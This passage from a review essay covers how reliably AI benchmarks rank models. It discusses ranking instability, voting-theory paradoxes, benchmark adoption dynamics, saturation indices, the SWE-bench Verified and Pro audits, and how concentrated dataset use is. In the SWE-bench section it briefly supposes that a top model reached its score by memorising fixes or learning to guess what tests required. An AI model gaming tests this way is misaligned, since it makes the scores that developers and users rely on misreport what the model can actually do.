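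Zheng and Yang borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners look for questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability. They first estimated each model's general abilities from all its answers, then looked for questions on which some model families did better or worse than those abilities predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences, and weighted them so that the mix of subjects and difficulty stayed the same.

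Choosing the questions and re-ranking the models with the same data would have been circular, so the researchers split the models into two halves by who had uploaded them. They used one half to choose which questions to keep, re-ranked the other half on those questions, and then swapped the halves. They also made 1,000 random selections of questions, with the same size and mix of subjects and difficulty, to provide a baseline that the 2021 re-rankings lacked.

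The rankings as a whole hardly changed. Their Kendall correlations with the original rankings were between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all the pairs from different families swapped places. The picture was very different for pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs that swapped, chosen questions | Near-tied pairs that swapped, random questions |
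|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random column shows how much of the swapping is noise from using fewer questions. On WinoGrande, all of it is noise. On the other four benchmarks, the kind of question also mattered, and the order of two closely matched models from different families was sometimes close to random. The researchers found no family that gained consistently across the benchmarks.

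A lead of less than one point on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of which model would lead on an equally reasonable version of it. Zheng and Yang do not suggest that their selection is a better test than the original. Some of the questions they removed may reflect real differences in what the families know.

### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) develops Hardt's comparison between benchmarks and voting, treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some suites, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, average the scores. Others, such as HELM, a large suite for language models, count how often each model beats the others and ignore the margins.

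In about 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate these conditions for benchmarks:

- No single task decides the order of the models regardless of the other tasks.
- If every task puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models take part.
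- The method works for any combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

The theorem applies to suites like HELM because they throw away the scores and keep only each task's order, which is the information on a ballot. HELM's method breaks the third condition. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R:

| Tasks | Best | Second | Third |
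|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | P | Q | R |
| 3 tasks | Q | R | P |
| 2 tasks | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. A majority vote therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner. HELM's method adds up the wins instead, so P and Q tie for first place with ten each, and R has seven.

A fourth model, S, does worse than Q on every task. It comes third in the first group of tasks, second in the next and last in the final one, so Q gains nine wins against S and P gains six. Adding S puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16, although P, Q and R have kept the same order on all nine tasks. (Zhang and Hardt's printed total for P is one win too high, which does not affect the order.)

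Averaging scores avoids this problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt tested that assumption by imagining that part of a task's answer key was replaced with random answers. On average, this shrinks the gaps between the models but leaves their order on that task unchanged. If 90% of the answers to task 4 in the invented table were random, B's lead over A on that task would shrink from 8 points to 0.8, and A would overtake B on the overall average.

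For seven real suites, they used a computer search to find the mixture of random answers that would scramble the final ranking most. They also measured how much the tasks in each suite disagreed, on a scale from 0 (all the same ranking) to 1 (unrelated rankings):

| Suite | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
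| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Suites with more disagreement were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96. Zhang and Hardt then added weaker models to the comparison among leading models on eleven suites that count wins. The correlation was weaker there, at 0.61. On more than half of these suites, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the list.

These results are close to worst cases, because the search looked for the most damaging mixture. Replacing 99% of a task's answers is nearly the same as dropping the task, so for suites that average scores, the test in effect changes the tasks' weights. The Open LLM Leaderboard also had low entry requirements, and Zhang and Hardt suggest that unusual models account for some of the disagreement on it.

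Even so, it is hard to make a benchmark suite both broad and stable. Tasks that test very different skills will rank models differently, so the final order depends on how much each task counts. If all the tasks agree, the ranking is stable, but a single task would have produced the same one. An unstable ranking can therefore be a sign that the suite covers the range of skills its designers intended, in which case the separate task scores are more informative than the total.

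### Image models that kept their order

The strongest evidence against the benchmark lottery comes from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to match the old one. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models barely changed. On one easier version of the new test, none of the original top 13 models moved by more than one place.

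According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, rankings on ImageNet are largely the same whether the metric allows one guess per photograph, allows five, or gives credit for any of several correct labels. This is reassuring, since about 20% of ImageNet's photographs have more than one plausible label.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) designed a much tougher challenge than a new test made in the same way as the original. They asked whether researchers would have judged the same models to be improvements if the field had settled on a completely different dataset. ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 training images in each, but shares none of its categories. The images came from a huge collection of web pictures, and software assigned them to categories by their captions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

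Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine network designs that were important steps in the field, from AlexNet in 2012 to Vision Transformers and later networks. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNot and tested it there. They took the ImageNet ranking from publicly available versions of the same designs, already trained on ImageNet. Because they knew this ranking beforehand, they could have kept adjusting the models until the same order appeared on ImageNot, so they fixed the number of training attempts per model in advance.

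All nine models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower, roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the relative improvements between models were nearly the same. The best network was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

This is strong evidence that the ImageNet ranking did not depend on the particular photographs or categories. Dehghani and colleagues' argument implies that at least some ranks would change. But the result is limited, partly because AlexNet and the best network are 28 points apart on ImageNet, so only a very unusual dataset would reverse them. Salaudeen and Hardt report that in a follow-up test on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images, some of the best models were so close that retraining the same network could change their order. They also mention an earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in which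 rankings carried over less consistently to small, older datasets such as Caltech-101.

The choice of models matters more, because Salaudeen and Hardt picked designs that had become popular partly by doing well on ImageNet. A design that failed on ImageNet in 2014 but would have done well on ImageNot could not appear in the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that ImageNet's winners were not flukes, but it cannot rule out that another dataset would have produced additional winners. Both datasets also use the same kind of task, sorting web pictures into 1,000 categories. VTAB's medical scans and simulated scenes differ more from ImageNet, and the rankings there were much less consistent.

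### One factor behind most language-model scores

Language models provide a different kind of evidence that rankings do not depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The research group Epoch AI compared the rankings that different benchmarks gave and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that does well in one subject usually does well in others.

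Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. According to its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this number is a very good guide to a model's score on any one of the benchmarks, which it would not be if they measured unrelated skills. The group also used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left. The first combination is general capability. Epoch AI jokingly calls the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

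Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar pattern by treating benchmarks like the parts of an intelligence test. Among 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, those that scored high on one of 14 benchmarks tended to score high on the others. Psychologists have long observed the same tendency in people and call the shared element the g factor.

If one factor explained everything, the choice of tasks would hardly matter, because any sensible set would rank the models in the same order. But a long period of rapid progress can produce high correlations between benchmarks by itself. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. Suppose four new models all beat four old ones on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks' rankings within each generation are unrelated. The Spearman correlation between the benchmarks would still average 0.76,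 which is higher than Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks in different categories. Real releases are not so neatly divided, but a correlation of this size is weak evidence that benchmarks agree on this year's best models.

Comparing models from a shorter period gives a better idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models from four recent families on 15 benchmarks. Each benchmark's average Kendall correlation with the others in its field ranged from 0.52, for a set of competition mathematics problems on which the weakest model scored zero, to 0.79. So, on average, a benchmark ordered between 10% and 24% of model pairs differently from the others in its field. That is quite a lot, given that the largest model had nearly 50 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the smallest.

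Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found a single factor and one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends on which tests are included. This weakens the common factor as evidence against community bias, because the 39 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index are themselves a selection. An ability cannot show up as a separate factor if no popular benchmark tests it. A wider selection that included safety tests, for example, could reveal differences like those found by Desai and colleagues, who reported opposite rankings for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

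### When the choice of tasks matters

Much of this evidence fits together once we separate the size of the gap between two models from how much that gap varies. Suppose that A is better than B by an amount *g* on average, over all the tasks a field could reasonably use. On single tasks the gap varies around that average, with a standard deviation of *s*. If a benchmark has *n* tasks, drawn independently from all the reasonable ones, the gap in its average score has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. When the gaps follow a bell curve, the chance that B comes out ahead is

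Φ(−*g*√*n* / *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*. The ratio *g*/*s* is the same effect size that Oh used.

| Effect size (*g*/*s*) | 1 task | 4 tasks | 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 2% | almost 0% |

Close competitors have a small *g*, and methods that work in different ways tend to have a large *s*, since each has its own strengths. Either makes the ratio smaller and the ranking less reliable. The order held in ImageNot because *g* was very large between AlexNet and the networks of 2020, and all the designs had to do the same kind of task. Forecasting has both problems, since new models improve on each other only slightly and the data come from sources as different as weather stations and electricity meters.

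The average effect size in Oh's comparisons was 0.53 on MMLU and 0.23 in forecasting with squared error. At those values, a single task would put the wrong model ahead about 30% and 41% of the time, respectively. With an effect size of 0.5, going from three datasets to six lowers the risk of a wrong order from 19% to 11%, a cut of about 43%. This roughly agrees with Roque and colleagues' result, though they were choosing among 13 methods rather than two.

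Adding tasks makes a ranking more reliable, provided that the tasks really are independent. Oh argues that it does not help, because the failure rates on MMLU were about the same with seven subjects as with 57. But the three tests use proportions and ratios, which have no reason to shrink as the number of tasks grows. The effect size is 0.5 whether a benchmark has four tasks or 25, while the risk of ranking models in the wrong order falls from 16% to 0.6%.

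The tasks in a benchmark often overlap. Two of VTAB's tasks, for example, use the same computer-generated pictures, and Dehghani and colleagues note that this gives those pictures extra weight in the average. A community that prefers one type of task creates the same problem on a larger scale. Adding more tasks of that type makes the ranking more precise only for that type. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, a hundred more two-text tasks would have made the Transformer's lead over the convolutional networks look more certain, but would have added no information about the single-text tasks, most of which the Transformer lost.

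## How a task becomes a standard benchmark

Benchmarks become standard through thousands of separate decisions by authors, reviewers, contest organisers and companies, who seldom write down their reasons. Researchers have documented some of the influences on these decisions quite well, but there is surprisingly little evidence about peer review, which critics of benchmarking often blame.

### What reviewers ask for

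Dehghani and colleagues claim that reviewers steer researchers towards familiar benchmarks, but they support this with only two sample complaints. They did not collect reviews, run a survey or count rejected papers. Others have repeated the claim without adding evidence. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical publications, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) conclude that benchmarks can "randomly reach an unjustified status through community vetting", citing Dehghani and colleagues' paper, *The Benchmark Lottery*.

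Written guidance is firmer evidence, though it comes from neighbouring fields of computing. SIGSOFT, a professional group for software engineering researchers, publishes one-page checklists for reviewers. According to *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (2021), one item is a comparison with state-of-the-art benchmarks. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on experiments in information access, contains a similar checklist. It says researchers should use established suites where suitable ones exist, and anyone who uses a home-made suite, or only part of a standard one, must explain why the standard suite would have been worse. This rule makes results easier to compare, but it also puts the burden of proof on researchers who choose an unfamiliar benchmark.

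Neither checklist shows how often reviewers apply such rules, or whether they penalize papers for leaving out an expected benchmark. Finding out would require comparing the reviews of similar papers with and without the benchmark. This is feasible because some conferences, such as ICLR, publish their reviews, including those of rejected papers.

The closest thing to a survey covers a different group, people who use benchmarks in their work. The interviews in *More than Marketing?* (2024) included six cases of choosing a benchmark because it was widely used, three of choosing one because its developer was trusted, and four of running one only because a customer had asked. They included no cases of running one purely because it was popular. The numbers are small, and these people did not have to satisfy peer reviewers, but popularity was clearly one of their reasons.

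### Influential papers and contests

A benchmark can spread when a later one includes it. Richard Socher and colleagues introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, in a 2013 paper about a new method. GLUE's designers included a version of it, SST-2, in 2018. Anyone who wanted a full GLUE score then had to test their model on film reviews, even if they had built it for something else.

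Eriksson and colleagues describe a general pattern in which developers introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, the model becomes popular, and researchers who want to compare their own models with it adopt the benchmark too. The original choice may have been a matter of convenience. An older example is the Lena image, part of a Playboy centrefold from November 1972 that became a standard test picture in image processing. According to the most credible account, researchers needed a picture and somebody happened to walk in with the magazine.

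Contests can also establish a benchmark. ImageNet became the standard test in computer vision after the unexpected success of its annual competition, which began in 2010. Dehghani and colleagues observe that benchmarks with leaderboards tend to attract many entries early on, which encourages makers of new datasets to set up leaderboards too. But researchers on recommender systems have rarely tested new models on data from Netflix's competition for better film recommendations, even though the contest was well known.

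### Cheap scoring

The computer scientist Walter Tichy, quoted in *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research*, says benchmarks are appealing because researchers can run them quickly and repeatedly without human subjects, and because many groups can share the work of building one.

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability from 2023, gives a model the description of a real problem in a public Python project, and the model has to change the code to fix it. A computer then runs two sets of tests, so nobody has to read the model's code. One set failed before the original human fix and should now pass, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

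For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review code that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They would have rejected many of the changes. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, and those three supply only 95 of its 500 problems.

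Building a maintainer's judgement into a benchmark takes a lot of time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would accept a model's code. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. They wrote down their criteria, which software tests and language models then apply, so scoring a new model is automatic.

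### Reporting by large developers

Companies that release new language models publish tables of benchmark scores, and the benchmarks they choose overlap. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Willison (2026) called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI companies love to list.

When a company omits a score that its rivals publish, readers presumably suspect that the score was low. Nobody has documented companies reasoning this way internally, but outsiders do follow developers' choices of benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs a public dashboard of model scores. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers were moving from SWE-bench Verified to a harder test, and the dashboard would now track the harder one.

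*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers report inconsistent sets of tests. In its collection of about 100,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Most published scores therefore have no second source, and what readers can learn about a model depends on which tests a single party chose to run.

### Why an early lead lasts

All these influences make a benchmark more attractive if people already use it. A simple mathematical model, Pólya's urn, isolates this effect. Two equally good benchmarks, A and B, start with one paper each. Every new paper picks one of them, with a probability proportional to the number of papers already using it.

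The first new paper is equally likely to use A or B. If it uses A, then A has two papers and B has one, so the odds that the next paper uses A are two to one. The chance that the first two new papers both use A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both use B is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that one uses A and the other uses B.

The same thing happens with any number of papers. If *n* new papers appear, the probability of one particular sequence in which *k* of them choose A is

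*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. So every split of the papers, from all A to all B, is equally likely. With 100 new papers, this is very different from what happens when each paper tosses a coin:

| Split of 100 new papers | Papers copy in proportion to past use | Papers toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
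| Between 45 and 55 for A | 11% | 73% |
| At least 75 for one benchmark | 51% | almost 0% |
| At least 90 for one benchmark | 22% | almost 0% |

The early choices mostly determine the outcome. If A has seven papers to B's three, it has a 91% chance of holding the majority in the long run. Its expected share stays at 70%, but its expected lead grows from four papers out of ten to 400 out of 1,000. Someone who saw only the later numbers might reasonably conclude that A was the better test, although the two are equally good by construction.

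Reviewers who insist on the most popular benchmark would make copying stronger than the proportional copying in the model. If a benchmark's chance of being chosen grew with the square of its past use, for example, every new paper would eventually use the same one. Unlike papers in the model, real papers can also report several benchmarks at once, which gives a new benchmark a chance to be adopted.

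Above all, the model leaves out quality. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found that only about half had results from three or more different dates. They also looked at what popular datasets had in common, and they advise makers of new benchmarks to aim for versatility, breadth and practical usefulness, which assumes that adoption isn't pure luck.

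A better benchmark can be slow to overtake a more popular one, though. Suppose B is better than A, and one paper in ten uses B for that reason while the other nine copy as before. If A has 90 of the first 100 papers, it will still have about 72% of the first 1,000 on average.

### How a standard wears out

Real benchmarks become less useful over time, which the urn model leaves out. The most detailed study of this is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They call a benchmark saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, since a new type of model might still pull ahead.

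To measure saturation, they take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A score *s* on a test with *n* questions gets a standard error of

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / √*n* ).

They then divide the gap by the combined error and convert the result to an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

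index = exp(−*R*²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 86%. The standard errors are 0.030 and 0.035, *R* is 0.87, and the index is 0.47, which is moderate.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* instead of the *n* in the usual formula for a standard error. Their tests ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors. But this treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. With the usual formula, *R* in the example would be 8.7 and the index practically zero, so the same scores would separate the models easily.

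The researchers tested how much such choices matter. Dividing by *n* left the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. But only 18% stayed in the same category on the five-level scale from very low to very high, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting the saturated ones.

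To choose benchmarks, the researchers read 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, had published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports named 190 benchmarks, and the researchers added highly cited ones from a literature search. They kept only text benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring rules and up-to-date results for several models, and those from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five reports. Finally, they added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. The sample therefore consists of benchmarks that had already succeeded, and provides little evidence about the many that few people use.

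Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Saturation here means that the top five models score about the same. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the leading models were all stuck at 30% would also count as saturated.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a statistical model that combined all the factors, but both results are weaker than they sound. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and this simple trend was not statistically significant. The 43% may be the more striking figure, because it means that many tests stop separating the leading models within two years. The relationship with the number of questions is partly built into the index formula, because a longer test has a smaller standard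 error and hence a lower index even if the scores are identical.

Several supposed protections made no clear difference:

- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private.
- **Open-ended answers.** Tests that require written answers did no better than multiple-choice ones.
- **More languages.** Multilingual tests were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

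Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Popularity made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for age. The correlation was a weak 0.22 with citations and only 0.05 with appearances in developers' reports. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmarks wear out because developers repeatedly optimise their models for them. If so, the tests that developers report most often should wear out faster. The weak correlations fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that models have improved a great deal since people wrote the older questions.

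Saturation can be good news, since it may mean models have mastered the task. A plateau can also be temporary. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape and found that 241 were flat for a time and then jumped.

### SWE-bench Verified

Most of these forces shaped the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The original version had 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, 850 of them from Django. Many were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct answers. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and released 500 of them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

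SWE-bench Verified had real-world problems, automatic scoring and the backing of a leading company, and its scores soon became standard in announcements of new models. Companies did not always test on the same number of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for an earlier Claude model, because some would not run properly. Epoch AI thinks the missing problems had little effect on scores.

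On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. The company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

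OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which AI developers use as training data. For some problems, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem when given hints. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If a model needed inside knowledge to pass them, a fair score could not go much above 84%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed a top score of 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5. That leaves 15 unsolved problems, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what the tests required, but the score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

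Developers kept reporting scores on the benchmark after OpenAI's announcement. The *SWE-bench Verified* listing on There's AI For That includes scores they reported for Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Vals AI, a company that tests models, eventually stopped running the benchmark on new ones because scores had saturated.

### Who proposed the successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released. It has longer tasks and covers four programming languages, but it uses the same basic method of real code changes and automatic tests. Within eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

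OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review, confirmed by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). An independent audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The post's author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

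No single replacement has become standard. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes another candidate, with much longer tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Notable backing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public tasks | OpenAI, from February to July |
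| DeepSWE | 113 tasks in five languages | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode (first version) | 150 tasks written by maintainers | Cognition, its maker |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 tasks, up to 20 hours each | Listed by Epoch AI |

SWE-bench Verified seems to have lost its place when it was no longer hard enough for the top models. OpenAI began its audit after progress slowed, and CAIS and Vals AI both said they moved on because models were near the top of the scale. Before then, researchers had kept using the benchmark even after Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems contained errors.

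SWE-Bench Pro's main attractions were that it was harder and already available in a format that developers knew. Quality mattered less in the choice. OpenAI checked whether models had seen the answers, and found fewer and milder cases than before. But it checked the tasks themselves thoroughly only after the recommendation, and found that they had the same kinds of flaws.

Commercial interest is harder to assess. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest developer-reported score, so the decision was convenient for OpenAI. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model and later retracted its advice, which a company protecting its image would have had reason to avoid.

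Cognition has a more obvious interest, since it trains its own models for software engineering and is therefore defining good code for a market in which it competes. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, which is a real argument for the benchmark's quality. But Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes that figure hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers an updated version, is labeled "Not enough info".

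FrontierCode does have the advantage of being difficult, which leaves developers plenty of room to show progress. In Cognition's first results, from June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

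## How concentrated benchmark use is, and whose tasks are used

If researchers copy each other's choice of benchmark, a few datasets should account for most published results. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues made the first count across all of machine learning, covering 2015 to 2020. They measured how heavily each research area relied on a few datasets, how often it borrowed datasets from other areas, and which institutions the popular datasets came from.

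Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website on which volunteers and Facebook researchers catalogued papers, datasets and scores. In June 2021 it listed 4,384 datasets and linked them to 60,647 papers. Some links were wrong because the site's software could link a paper to a dataset that the paper mentioned several times but did not use. The researchers therefore kept a link only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. They also left out datasets that nobody had reused and small research areas. This left 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets for the analysis of concentration, in 133 areas such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

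### Measuring concentration

Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when an area uses all its datasets equally often, and it approaches 1 as a single dataset takes nearly all the uses. If dataset *i* has *x*ᵢ uses, and *n* datasets have *m* uses each on average, the coefficient is

*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*).

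Suppose an area has four datasets, used 70, 20, 5 and 5 times. The differences between the six pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 420. The mean is 25 uses, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, and *G* is 0.525. With four datasets, *G* cannot exceed 0.75 however unequal the uses are. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied it by *n*/(*n* − 1), which here is 4/3 and gives 0.70.

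In 2020 the median area had a corrected coefficient of 0.60, the same as four datasets used 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. After allowing for the size and age of each area, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. That is roughly the change from 52, 28, 12 and 8 uses to 60, 25, 10 and 5.

In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch summed up the trend as communities using fewer and fewer datasets. But the Gini coefficient can rise even when an area uses more datasets. If an area uses two datasets 50 times each, its coefficient is 0. If eight new datasets then get one use each, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.81, although the area now uses ten datasets and the original two have fallen from 100% to 93% of uses. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a growing number of rarely used datasets rather than a shrinking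 choice, though new datasets struggle to gain use either way.

### Borrowed datasets

ImageNet's makers designed it for recognising objects in photographs, and researchers now also use it to test programs that generate images. Koch and colleagues counted how often this kind of borrowing happens, and how many of the datasets in each area were its own creations. The table gives the median for each group of areas:

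| Research areas | Uses that involved a borrowed dataset | Datasets created for the area's own task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

A typical research area created most of the datasets it used, but its papers used datasets from other areas more often. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset made for image generation.

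Koch suggested in an interview that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a widely recognised one so that others will take their paper seriously. This would be a clear example of community bias, but the study did not test it. Borrowing can also be sensible, as when researchers add new labels to an old dataset to fit a new task. The Papers With Code data do not separate these cases from datasets reused unchanged.

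Researchers in language processing borrowed datasets less than others did, created more of their own, and concentrated on popular ones more slowly. Whether concentration in language processing rose or fell depended on the details of the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be easier to collect and label, but they leave the question open. These findings fit a little awkwardly with Dehghani and colleagues' argument, because GLUE, their main example of community bias, comes from the part of the field where the trend toward concentration was weakest.

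### Where the popular datasets came from

Twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, introduced the datasets that account for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the last part of the study. The researchers credited each dataset to the institution of its last author. They left out the very popular CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets because the thesis that introduced them was missing from their database of affiliations. If these had been included, seven institutions would have accounted for more than half of the uses.

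Koch said in the interview that most of the twelve institutions owed their place to one or two datasets, so this concentration does not mean that elite institutions produce many popular datasets. If a few datasets account for half of all uses, a few institutions will too, whoever they are.

Prestige may help a dataset spread. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with four of the unpopular ones. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, and well-funded laboratories may also make better datasets. Popularity was more clearly associated with having a public leaderboard, which seven of the popular datasets had and none of the unpopular ones did. Popular datasets were no more likely to be part of a competition (two, compared with three of the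 unpopular ones).

Ott and colleagues also found that, across all years, the most-used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the rest. Use was more even among datasets with first results in 2018, where it took the top 22% in language and 21% in vision to match the rest. Datasets of the same age have had the same time to attract users, so part of the overall unevenness probably comes from older datasets' head start. Copying alone can also produce a lopsided split between equally good benchmarks, as the urn model showed, so we cannot judge from these figures whether researchers chose well.

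Both studies depend on Papers With Code, which was incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated that it contained only about a third of the papers that had set records on a sample of 20 datasets. Koch and colleagues found that the missing papers tended to have little influence. If they also tended to use obscure datasets, real use was more spread out than the counts suggest.

Koch and colleagues consider some concentration "necessary and healthy". They add that some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available to only a few organisations. They do not claim that concentration did harm. Koch said in the interview that the study measured the extent of a risk, not whether scientific progress had suffered.

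Face recognition is one example of a task in which sponsors had an obvious interest. Researchers relied mainly on eight datasets. Four of them were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses. Microsoft later withdrew one of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, after a controversy over privacy.

### Benchmarks for language models

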